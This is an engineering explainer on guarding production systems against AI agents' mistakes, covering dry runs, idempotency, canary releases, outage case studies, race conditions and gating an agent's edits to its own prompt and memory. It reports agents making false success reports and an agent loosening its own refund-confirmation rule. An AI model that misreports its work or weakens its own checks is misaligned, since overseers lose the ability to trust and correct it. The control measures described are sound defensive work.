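The watchdogs detect hangs, slowdowns and errors, so they rarely catch a wrong result that looks normal. Such silent failures made up 15 of the 100 cases in the original study. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (2022) examined 109 such failures and found that most violated a guarantee the system had provided since its first stable release. Its tool, Oathkeeper, infers rules from past failures and checks them while the system runs, with 1.27% overhead.

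*Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) describes T2C, a tool that turns developers' existing tests into checks on a running system. One ZooKeeper test creates a temporary record called `/stest`, disconnects the client and confirms that the record disappears. In a real failure, some temporary records with other names stayed behind. T2C replaces the fixed name with a variable so that the check applies to the records real clients create. T2C's checkers caught 15 of 20 reproduced silent failures, compared with five for Oathkeeper's method.

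The same study repeatedly ran the original tests against the live system, which is much like a canary write with fixed contents. This caught one of the 20 failures, and on average 47.4% of the checks raised false alarms because the tests assumed a test environment. Dropping the tests that failed in a trial run brought the false-alarm rate below 2% in every system. A new canary therefore needs a trial period in production before it is allowed to block anything.

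In *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the checkers. It produced 334 checkers from 400 tests, and 300 of them were correct on other tests. The checkers cost about 60 cents each. They detected 5.2 times as many faults as T2C's checkers, though the researchers had planted these faults. They slowed one system by at most 2.7% and another by up to 40.3%.

Most of these checkers test the result of a real operation, so they would catch an agent's bad write only after it happened. But a harness can check them before a migration and refuse to start it if any alarm has gone off in the past hour.

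### Asking for permission without acting

Some services will assess a request without carrying it out. This command asks EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, whether the caller may shut down and delete one:

```bash
aws ec2 terminate-instances --instance-ids i-0123456789abcdef0 --dry-run
```

According to AWS's *dryRun*, an EC2 dry run returns a `DryRunOperation` error if the caller has permission and an `UnauthorizedOperation` error if not. A harness that treats every error as a failure would therefore block every action. Unlike the dry runs described earlier, EC2's also doesn't list what the action would affect.

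Amazon's encryption key service can test a request, checking its parameters as well as its permissions. AWS bills each test as a normal request and counts it towards the same quota, so an agent that tests every call may use up the quota its real calls need. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026) reports that Kinesis, Amazon's data streaming service, gained a similar option on 1 September.

In Kubernetes, `kubectl auth can-i delete deployment/shop -n production` checks only whether the access rules allow the deletion, so it can return "yes" even if no deployment called `shop` exists. `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` sends a proposed change to the cluster, which validates the change and applies its policies but doesn't save it. This catches errors such as a misspelled field or a forbidden setting. The dry run doesn't start the software, so it can't detect that a machine lacks the memory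 to run it.

These probes don't test whether the action is the right one. An in-house script may also accept `--dry-run` but ignore it, so that the test actually deletes the data. People should try the flag on disposable data before a harness relies on it.

### When a write may or may not have happened

Suppose an agent sends a customer a €40 refund and the connection times out. Either the request never arrived and the agent should retry, or the payment service made the refund but its reply got lost, in which case retrying would pay the customer twice.

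Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives a definition of this problem. Let *h* and *h*′ be the two histories, Γ what the agent can observe and *A* the set of safe next steps. The agent is stuck when

$$\Gamma(h) = \Gamma(h') \quad \text{and} \quad A(h) \cap A(h') = \varnothing$$

The histories look the same, and no single step is safe in both. A better model may guess better, but it has no way to be certain. (Asking a person is usually safe in both cases, though the customer has to wait.)

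There are two ways out. The agent can look up whether the refund exists, which makes the histories distinguishable. Or the service can make a retry harmless by accepting an *idempotency key*, a label for the intended operation that it will act on only once. In a PostgreSQL table with a uniqueness rule on `request_id`, this takes one extra line:

```sql
INSERT INTO refunds (request_id, order_id, amount_cents)
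VALUES ('refund-request-7741', 58213, 4000)
ON CONFLICT (request_id) DO NOTHING;
```

The agent can run this statement five times and the table will still contain one refund.

Wang tested both remedies with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model did the same simulated tasks with two versions of the tools and the same injected faults. In one set of tasks, where the system carried out the action but dropped the reply, tools with protections such as idempotency reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points across 72 matched pairs (95% confidence interval 37.5 to 76.4). The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this result follows from the design, since a service that honours idempotency keys can't easily make duplicates. But the reduction also implies that the models produced duplicates in at least 56.9% of these cases with ordinary tools.

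In another set, the tool sometimes reported success when the change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. Letting the agent verify the result reduced false final reports by 27.8 points on average. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek, 35.4 for Qwen and zero for GPT, which already reported cautiously enough to avoid these errors. Wang caused the faults deliberately, so the figures show how much the protections help when a reply goes missing but not how often that happens. A smaller test on an SQLite database showed the same pattern, with nine duplicates with the weaker tools and none with the stronger ones.

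*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tested the simpler practice of checking before retrying. When faults were most frequent, an agent activating customer accounts repeated an action in 72% of runs if it retried without checking and in 20% if it checked first. The gap overstates the benefit of checking, because the prompt told the first agent to retry without it. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked and never retried did about as well as one that checked and then retried if necessary.

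Checking doesn't prevent every duplicate, partly because a replica may lag behind. The agent should check the server that accepts the writes, and only after waiting long enough for a delayed request to arrive or expire.

The paper builds the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. If the harness recomputes the key for a retry that falls in the next block, the service treats the retry as a new request and pays twice. If a customer is owed two identical refunds in the same block, the service treats the second as a duplicate and doesn't pay it. Using a number from the refund request as the key avoids both problems.

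### Probes that do harm

The most common harm is leftover test records. A canary that writes a record every hour and never deletes any leaves 8,760 false records a year, and someone will eventually include them in a sales report. Giving each record an expiry date is a useful backup in case a deletion fails.

A canary can also set off real work. A test order might make the warehouse pack a parcel or the shop charge a card. Downstream programs can ignore records in the reserved namespace, but then the canary no longer tests those programs. A reasonable compromise is to let them process the record up to the last step that has an outside effect. An order confirmation, for instance, can go to an address the shop owns.

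Probes also add load, often at the worst time. If a service is slow because it is overloaded, a harness that keeps retrying its canary makes the overload worse. For the 50,000 prices, one canary per batch is enough, with a time limit and no automatic retry. Even a query about capacity can be dangerous, as in October 2021, when one set off Facebook's worldwide outage.

Some probes destroy evidence, even ones that seem only to read data. SQLite, a file-based database, can write changes to a separate file called the write-ahead log and copy them into the main file later, in a step called a checkpoint. When the last program closes the database, SQLite normally runs a checkpoint and deletes the log. If the log is damaged, SQLite ignores the changes it can't validate, then deletes the log, which may hold the only copy of them.

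*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included such a recovery among 12 repair tasks for agents. Opening the database before saving the log can erase the pages needed for the repair. The agent did this in at least one of three attempts in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and agent software tested. Most engineers would look at the database first when facing an unfamiliar fault, and with most faults that is harmless.

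If no other program is using the database, one line preserves the evidence:

```bash
mkdir evidence && cp -p shop.db shop.db-wal evidence/
```

The agent then makes a second copy and opens only that one. During a repair, the harness can enforce this by refusing to open the original until the saved log exists. Outside repairs, the rule would cause constant false alarms, because a healthy SQLite database in this mode usually has a log beside it while programs are using it.

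## Smoke tests and canary releases before a full deployment

Unlike a repair to a damaged database, which may allow only one attempt, a software deployment can be tried on one server before it runs on all of them. A *smoke test* is a short test of a new deployment's most basic functions, such as whether it starts and answers a request. A *canary release* deploys the new version to a small share of machines or users, where it is compared with the old version before wider deployment. Unlike a canary write, a canary release involves real customers, so some of them will experience any fault it reveals.

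### One deployment, step by step

Suppose an agent has rewritten an online shop's checkout service, which runs in a Kubernetes cluster and uses an orders database managed by Terraform. The new version stores more payment details, so the agent has also turned on disk encryption for the database. The deployment stops if any step fails.

1. The harness validates the configuration. `terraform validate` catches a misspelled setting, but it is also worth loading each file with the program that will read it in production, since that program may have limits of its own.
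2. It previews the change. `terraform plan` lists what Terraform would create, alter and destroy. `kubectl diff` uses a server-side dry run to show what would change in the cluster.
3. It starts one server with the new version, away from customers, and runs a smoke test. The test logs in, buys a hidden product with a test card and reads the order back.
4. It rehearses the rollback by returning that server to the old version and checking that the old version can read the new order.
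5. It sends 1% of customers to the new version. It also starts the same number of fresh servers with the old version as a control group, because a server that has just started is often slow until its caches fill.
6. It waits until both groups have handled enough requests, then compares their errors, response times and completed orders.
7. It widens the release to 5%, 25% and 100% of customers, repeating the comparison before each increase and keeping the old version ready.

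In this example the preview is what saves the shop. Amazon's database service can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform would delete the orders database and create an empty one. The harness can look for deletions in the saved plan and apply that same plan only if there are none:

```bash
terraform plan -out=release.tfplan &&
terraform show -json release.tfplan |
jq -e 'all(.resource_changes[]; .change.actions | index("delete") | not)' &&
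terraform apply release.tfplan
```

Terraform records a replacement as a deletion and a creation, so this check catches replacements as well as outright deletions. A team that routinely replaces servers would get false alarms, but it could limit the check to databases and disks. A preview can also go out of date before the agent applies it.

The rollback rehearsal matters because restoring old code doesn't restore old data. If the new version saves a €40 order as 4,000 cents and the old version reads the number as euros, a rollback turns it into a €4,000 order. Teams usually prevent this by releasing a version that can read both formats before releasing one that writes the new format. Similarly, `kubectl rollout undo` restores the previous version of the software but not settings that the agent edited in a separate configuration object.

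### How many requests are enough

If the new version fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* requests in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. The approximation is poor for very small samples, so the last column uses the exact formula.

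| Requests | Chance of seeing a 1% fault | Chance of seeing a 0.1% fault | Upper bound if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 45% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 95% | 26% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |

A smoke test of five requests will catch a version that can't start or can't take payments at all. But it will miss a fault that affects 1% of requests about 19 times out of 20, so a version that passes still needs a canary release.

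Small services take a long time to collect this many canary requests. If the shop handles 100 checkout requests a minute, a 1% canary gets one a minute and needs about five hours to reach 299 and two days to reach 2,995. A 10% canary needs half an hour and five hours. The larger share harms no more customers than the smaller one if failures are visible immediately and the harness stops at the first one, but it harms many more if the fault takes a day to appear.

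The calculation assumes that requests are independent and that the sample resembles the full traffic. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that treating several cases from one user session as independent can understate the uncertainty. Suppose the new checkout fails for the 1% of customers who pay with gift cards. If 300 requests come from only ten customers, the chance that any of those customers pays with a gift card is about 10%, however many requests they make. A canary run on a Tuesday morning also doesn't test Friday evening's load or month-end invoices.

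The 3/*n* rule is also only useful when failures are normally absent. Suppose 0.5% of checkout requests always fail, mostly because of expired cards. A sound new version would have only a 22% chance of completing 299 requests without a failure. The harness therefore needs a control group, and comparing two groups takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1%, with a 5% false alarm rate, each group needs about 4,700 requests.

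Checking the results too often also raises the false-alarm rate, from 5% to about 19% if the harness runs the same test ten times as the data comes in and stops at the first bad result. Lonkar recommends statistical methods designed for repeated checks, or a fixed operational limit. A limit such as "stop after 20 failed payments in an hour" is crude, but the harness can check it every second.

### Canary analysis at Google and Microsoft

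Large companies automated these comparisons years ago. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system, CAS, that evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. A separate rollout program deployed a change to part of a service, then sent CAS the list of machines with the change, the machines to use as a control and the time period to compare.

Each check in CAS used a statistical test to compare one measurement, such as the crash rate, between the two groups. If any check failed, the whole evaluation failed. CAS returned PASS, FAIL or, if the result was inconclusive, NONE. It gave no confidence score, so that rollout programs wouldn't each need their own threshold. It needed at least five minutes of data. Checking a few measurements that clearly reflected a service's health worked better than checking everything the service could report.

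To limit false alarms, CAS learned how each service usually behaved during a release and ignored failed checks that were typical of it. But if somebody kept retrying a bad release, CAS eventually treated the fault as normal and let it through. Davidovič and Beyer expected this risk to shrink as people learned to investigate failures rather than retry. An agent can retry 50 times overnight, so a harness that uses a learning system like CAS should limit retries. CAS was also most lenient with services that had no history, such as one an agent has just built.

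Davidovič and Beyer estimate that CAS probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and report noticeably more outage reviews in groups that didn't use it. That comparison is weak evidence, since teams that adopt a safety tool may be more careful anyway. Davidovič and Beyer considered measuring the benefit by letting a random subset of failed releases through, but doubted this would give a clear answer because many other factors affect how bad an outage gets.

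Microsoft's Azure cloud ran more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters received several on the same day. When machines began to crash, Microsoft often couldn't tell which deployment was responsible, or whether any was. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to work this out.

Gandalf groups error messages into types and forecasts how often each should occur, based on the past 30 days. It treats a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast as an anomaly. Each fault then counts as a vote against the components deployed on that machine before it, and in favour of those deployed shortly after it, since a later deployment can't have caused it. A vote has a weight of 8 if the fault and the deployment were within an hour of each other, and 4, 2 or 1 over longer periods. Gandalf rules out a component unless at least 80%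 of the machines with the fault had received that deployment. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases decides whether enough machines and customers are affected to stop the rollout.

The fast part of the analysis looks at the hour before and after each deployment and reaches a decision in about five minutes. The slow part looks at 30 days and takes about three hours. Microsoft needed both because some failures appear late. For example, one network update caused crashes between 24 and 72 hours after deployment, long after most canary releases would have ended.

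Li and colleagues report that from January to November 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the machines that host customers' virtual machines, and 92.4% of its alarms for that software were correct. They also say it caught 100% of bad rollouts, but they mean only that none caused a high-impact outage. Of the rollouts it blocked, 99.2% were still in the three test environments that come before production.

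For the services that create and manage virtual machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms over about 1,200 regional deployments. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real problems. The paper gives the share of problems caught as 99.8%, but these counts imply 37 out of 39, or 94.9%. The higher figure matches the share of approved deployments that were sound. A system that approved every deployment would score about 97% on that measure, because bad deployments are rare. Missing about 5% of problems is still very good for a system dealing with so many overlapping changes.

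People could also override Gandalf. It stopped one update at an early stage of the rollout, but the team responsible argued from experience that its software hadn't caused the failures, and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage for the same reason, and the team then found a fault in its own code. An agent can produce a plausible argument for dismissing any alarm, so it shouldn't be able to dismiss one by itself.

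### Three changes that skipped the stages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that, according to The Hacker News (2024), crippled millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike put new versions of its software through automated tests, use inside the company and release to early adopters, but The Stack reports that rapid updates, which contain data about new threats, did not go through those stages.

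CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch in counts. The format for one kind of threat data had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier updates had accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read a 21st value. One of the July updates specified what to match in that field, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

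A validator should have rejected the file but had a bug. CrowdStrike deployed the file partly because of a stress test in March and four earlier updates that had worked. By the exact version of the 3/*n* rule, four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. None of the four updates had used the last field, so they provided no evidence about this fault.

Google Cloud failed in a similar way on 12 June 2025, according to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Two weeks earlier, Google had added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to its cloud is authorised and within quota. It released the new code region by region, and nothing went wrong, because the code ran only for a kind of policy that didn't exist yet. On 12 June somebody added such a policy with some fields left blank by mistake.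 Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

Google's staged release did not test the part that failed, so even millions of successful requests would not have revealed the problem. A canary release of new code has to include the inputs that the code was written to handle. According to Google's report, introducing the feature gradually behind a switch, starting with internal projects, would have exposed the fault in staging.

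On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a file listing the traits that a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people. A database query regenerated the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network. That day, engineers changed the database's permissions, which let the query read a second set of tables and filled the file with duplicates. The program that read the file normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. When the file listed more than 200, the program crashed instead of rejecting it.

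The permission change itself was gradual, and only the updated part of the database produced bad files. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again. This made the outage harder to understand, and engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's automated probe detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors, but there was no tripwire to stop new files from going out, and the network kept receiving them until engineers stopped them at 14:24.

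| Outage | What spread | How it spread | Cheap check that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Data about new threats | To customers' computers, without the stages for new software | Compare the number of fields with the number of values, and load the file on one Windows computer |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A quota policy | To every region within seconds | Reject a policy with blank fields |
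| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A list of traits for detecting bots | To the whole network every five minutes | Count the traits and look for duplicates |

Cloudflare's check would have taken a few lines:

```python
names = [f["name"] for f in features]
if not 30 <= len(names) <= 200 or len(names) != len(set(names)):
    raise SystemExit("bad feature list: keep using the old file")
```

The test for duplicates is useful even if the file stays under the limit, because exactly doubling 60 traits would have given only 120, and a count alone would not have caught the error.

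All three companies already released code in stages, but their outages came from changes to data or configuration, which they released separately and much faster. They did this because attackers change their methods quickly and quotas have to match everywhere. However, the programs failed almost as soon as they used the bad data. Trying each file on one machine for a minute, with requests that used the new data, would probably have revealed all three faults, and a minute's delay would rarely matter.

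An agent could easily repeat this mistake, because editing a setting or a table row looks less serious than deploying software. The harness would be safer if it put any file or row that live software reads through the same stages as code.

The three recoveries also show how much the rollback method matters. Google had built an off switch into the new code. Its engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned the feature off everywhere within 40, although the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because restarting servers overloaded the database. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed during startup often couldn't download the correction, so people had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July. A rollback rehearsal therefore has to start with the new version crashed, because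 a rehearsal on a healthy server doesn't test whether a crashed one can receive the fix.

### Staged releases for configuration

Canary analysis has since become more widely available and spread to configuration. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips announced an open-source tool that Google and Netflix had developed from Netflix's internal system. Recent work mostly aims to stop changes from skipping the canary through a faster deployment path.

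CrowdStrike added deployment stages and acceptance checks for its threat data, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). Google promised to copy global data gradually, with time to detect problems. Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, again from a configuration change that reached its whole network in seconds. The outage affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare concedes in *Code Orange* (2025) that such speed is rarely necessary.

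By spring 2026 Cloudflare had built Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and rolls the change back automatically if something goes wrong. Teams could do this before, but many didn't because each had to build much of it themselves. Programs that receive unreadable data now keep using the last good version. If there isn't one, a program such as the bot detector lets traffic through without its scores. Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it, which is plausible for a crash that happens on loading. Cloudflare gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for Snapstone.

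For one of its systems, Cloudflare releases changes to free customers first. That limits the harm to paying customers, but it makes the sample less representative, because a fault in a feature that only large companies use won't appear until a later stage.

Even Google doesn't yet roll out every configuration change in stages. In February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter disrupted its Gemini models for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). The fault appeared only with certain requests, and the remedies included adding mandatory validation checkpoints to the rollout process.

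Somebody also has to decide what to measure for each new service. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes a program that finds the measurements a service already produces and generates dashboards and alerts from them soon after the service is first deployed. This would suit agents that create many small services, provided the services use standard components that report the same things. The program can't measure whether the shop charged the right price, so a person still has to add that check.

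There is less evidence about agents carrying out these releases themselves. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 records on AI in network and IT operations. It found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change configurations. It recommends that even an agent's proposed fix, such as switching off a feature after a bad deployment, should pass policy checks and a canary release with automatic rollback. Those checks are sensible for a new fix, but they would delay a return to a version that was working an hour ago, so a rehearsed rollback should need fewer checks than the change it reverses.

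### When an agent changes itself

Some agents rewrite their own prompts, memories and tool settings based on the results of their work. These edits are configuration changes too, and they reach the live system as soon as the agent saves them. Lonkar proposes treating each update as a release with four states: candidate, audit-passed, canary and committed.

Suppose a shop's support agent notices that customers dislike confirming small refunds, and adds a line to its own prompt to skip confirmation below €20. With this update, the agent might complete more tasks but also send more refunds to the wrong card.

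Under Lonkar's scheme, the harness freezes the update before testing it on new cases, so the agent can't alter it after seeing the results. The update must improve at least one chosen measure by a meaningful amount, without worsening any protected measure, such as the share of refunds to the right card, by more than a set margin. It must also obey fixed rules, such as limits on which tools the agent may use, regardless of its scores.

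The canary release comes next, and it can restrict the new version's actions as well as its share of traffic. The new version might handle 2% of refund requests for three days, with a limit of €20 per refund and no access to other payment tools. For an agent that changes records, Lonkar suggests it may be better to have a person approve each action, or to run the new version in "shadow mode", where it proposes actions but doesn't carry them out.

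The canary needs a stop condition, written beforehand, and someone with the authority to stop it. Here, the harness could stop it after one refund to the wrong card, and the support manager could stop it at any time. The agent shouldn't decide whether its own canary continues. It also mustn't change itself during the canary, because the version being observed would then differ from the one that passed the tests. The harness can enforce this by comparing a hash of the agent's prompt, memory and settings with the approved hash before each session. An agent that normally adds to its memory as it works would fail this check, so it needs a read-only memory during the canary or a separate store for new notes.

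Lonkar's only experiment is a simulation, with no real agents. It ran 3,000 campaigns of ten updates, and each update was equally likely to be good or harmful. When the scoring program's scores were 0.25 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, a gate that relied only on those scores accepted a harmful update in 2,997 campaigns. About three campaigns would contain no harmful updates by chance, so the gate probably failed in every campaign that contained one. A gate that also measured the scoring program's error, by comparing it with a more reliable procedure on separate cases, accepted no harmful updates.

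The numbers Lonkar chose more or less guarantee this result. A harmful update lowered true performance by 0.10, but the generous scorer reported a gain of 0.15, above the 0.05 needed to pass. When the scorer was too generous by only 0.10, neither gate accepted a harmful update. The simulation is still a useful warning for teams that use one AI model to judge another's changes, because a larger sample doesn't correct a biased judge. The trusting gate did just as badly with 80,000 cases as with 5,000.

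The careful gate needs a lot of test data. With 5,000 test cases for each metric on each update, and another 5,000 to estimate the scorer's error, it accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates. It needed 20,000 of each to accept them all. Few teams could manage that for a one-line prompt change, so most would have to rely more on fixed rules, a tightly limited canary and a rollback that works.

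Rollback is harder for an agent than for a checkout service. Restoring the old prompt doesn't remove notes that the new version saved to memory, and a note such as "small refunds don't need confirmation" could cause the same problem under the old prompt. The harness should save a copy of the memory before the canary and restore it along with the old prompt. Restoring them doesn't recover money already sent to the wrong card, so the limit of €20 per refund has to be in place before the canary starts.

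## Keeping a check true until the action runs

A check is evidence only of what was true when it ran, and that may change before the action. Programmers call the gap between check and action *time of check to time of use*, or TOCTOU. In October 2025, a change during such a gap cut off DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region, along with many services that depended on it.

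### The AWS failure of October 2025

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the company kept those addresses current. A planner program regularly wrote a new plan listing the load balancers each DynamoDB name should lead to. Three worker programs in separate locations each picked up the latest plan and applied it to one name at a time. Any one of them could do the whole job if the others failed.

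Before applying a plan, a worker checked once that it was newer than the last plan applied. On the night of 19 October, that wasn't enough:

1. One worker began applying a plan but met unusually long delays and had to retry its update on several names.
2. Meanwhile, the planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second worker took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every name.
4. The second worker then started a clean-up job, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
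5. At about the same time, the delayed worker reached DynamoDB's main regional name and applied its old plan there, overwriting the newer one. Its check was long out of date.
6. The clean-up job deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and the name lost all its addresses.

New connections to DynamoDB began failing at 11:48 pm Pacific time. The deletion had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any worker from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Customers could connect again by 2:40 am, but resulting failures, some involving load-balancer health checks, lasted until the afternoon.

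The workers did use transactions and locks. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* gives a machine-made transcript of AWS engineer Craig Howard's talk about the locking. Each update began by deleting a lock record and creating it again, and the whole update failed if the record wasn't exactly what the worker expected. This stopped two workers from changing the same name at once, but it didn't check whether the plan was still the newest.

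*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (Demirbas, 2025) reproduces the failure in TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a program can explore the possible orders of events. The failure couldn't happen when a worker received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one indivisible step. When these were three separate steps, the program found an order of events in which a worker deleted the live plan.

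### How likely a change is

If relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one during a gap of length *t* is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here are some results for six relevant changes an hour:

| Gap | What might take this long | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | A program checks a fact and then acts | 0.02% |
| 10 seconds | A model plans its next step | 1.7% |
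| 10 minutes | A person approves the action | 63% |
| 1 hour | The person is at lunch | 99.8% |

Even the smallest of these chances adds up over many actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, each with a 100-millisecond gap after its check, there is an 81% chance that a change falls in at least one of those gaps.

The formula assumes that changes are unrelated to the length of the gap, which is often too optimistic. At AWS, a worker could be delayed because another worker was updating the same name, so long gaps and conflicting changes tended to occur together. An attacker can also time a change to fall in the gap.

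### Checking again at the last moment

The simplest remedy is to repeat the check just before acting. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten open-source agents that operate web browsers, changing web pages while the agents were planning. In one case, the user had asked for a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the agent clicked "buy". All ten agents failed every test in which a price or stock level changed.

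The researchers then gave one agent a monitor that recorded changes to the page and stopped the next action if it found any. This cut the gap between check and action from about ten seconds, spent planning, to 0.13 seconds. The agent had failed all 14 cases without the monitor and failed none with it, in ten runs of each. A warning about changing pages in the agent's prompt made no measurable difference. The monitor can also stop an action because an advertisement refreshed, so it will cause false alarms on busy pages.

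Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had already studied the problem in agents that call tools. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 everyday tasks involving banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. They judged by hand that 56 of these contained a possible gap, because one tool call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. They tried three defences with GPT-4o:

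- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% of those the agent planned itself.
- Combining two calls into one tool shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. These vulnerabilities were opportunities for something to go wrong, and the study didn't measure actual harm. The most useful result is the combined tool, which by the formula above makes a change between the check and the action about 24 times less likely. It works only if the agent doesn't need to think between the two calls.

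Even when a check runs just before a write, the data can change between the two. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of check on a PostgreSQL database. When other programs made changes at random times, a separate check just before the write let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. In one busy setting, 66% of writes without any check were unsafe. But when the researchers forced a change between the check and the write, the separate check did no better than no check.

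### Making the check part of the write

A database can close the gap by testing the condition and making the change in one step:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunding'
WHERE id = 58213 AND status = 'returned';
```

If another agent has already started this refund, the status is no longer "returned", so PostgreSQL reports that the update changed zero rows. The harness must treat zero rows as a refusal and stop, because PostgreSQL doesn't raise an error. The transaction can't include an outside payment service, so the harness should first claim the order with this update and then send the payment with an idempotency key.

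Many services let a program send a write with the version of the data it last read. The service rejects the write if the current version is different.

| System | What the program sends | Result if the version has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Web services using HTTP | An `If-Match` header with the version label, or ETag | Error 412 |
| Kubernetes | The object's `resourceVersion` | Error 409 |
| DynamoDB | A condition expression such as `version = :v` | `ConditionalCheckFailedException` |

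The protection usually works only if the program includes the version, and some web services ignore `If-Match`. A developer can test for this by sending a change to a test record with a deliberately wrong version, which the service should reject. DynamoDB's condition expressions can also test other facts in the same record, such as whether an order is still unpaid.

A version check stops the write after any change to the record, even a harmless one, because every change produces a new version. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent waiting to send an £80 refund under a limit of £100. If the customer's name changes or the limit falls to £90, the refund is still fine. If the limit falls to £50 or another worker sends the refund first, the agent must stop.

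Zheng and colleagues measured this trade-off by introducing a change between the check and each write. Some changes made the write unsafe, and others were harmless.

| Check | Share of all attempts that ended in an unsafe write | Share of harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version of the whole system | 0% | 100% |
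| Version of the row | 0% | 80% |
| Conditions inside the write | 0% | 0% |

The explicit conditions did so well partly because they covered every danger in this part of the test. When the researchers added five dangers that the conditions left out, such as an expired approval, the conditions let the write through every time. Checking the row's version caught three of the five. A version check is therefore safer when nobody is sure which facts matter, and explicit conditions are better when harmless changes are common.

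The harness should keep the version number itself and not ask the model to repeat it. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of attempts ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when the harness supplied it. Most of the unsafe writes came from one small model, Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its requests, it wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number matched the new version, so the check let the write through.

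After a refusal, the agent also needs to know why. When the same researchers told four small models only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried the unsafe write in 48.2% of cases. This fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and its current value.

### Write skew

A condition can also fail when it depends on rows that the write doesn't change. Suppose a hospital requires at least one doctor on call, and Alice and Bob are both on call tonight. Each asks a scheduling agent for the night off.

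| Step | Alice's agent | Bob's agent | Doctors on call after both commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts two doctors on call | Counts two doctors on call | |
| 2 | Removes Alice | Removes Bob | |
| 3 | Commits | Commits | None |

This is called *write skew*. Each transaction would have been safe alone. Under *snapshot isolation*, a common database setting, each transaction sees the data as it was when it began, and the database cancels one only if both change the same row. These two transactions changed different rows, so the database allows both, and checking row versions wouldn't reveal the conflict either.

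PostgreSQL's strictest setting, `SERIALIZABLE`, prevents this:

```sql
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL SERIALIZABLE;
UPDATE doctors SET on_call = false
WHERE name = 'Alice'
  AND (SELECT count(*) FROM doctors WHERE on_call) >= 2;
COMMIT;
```

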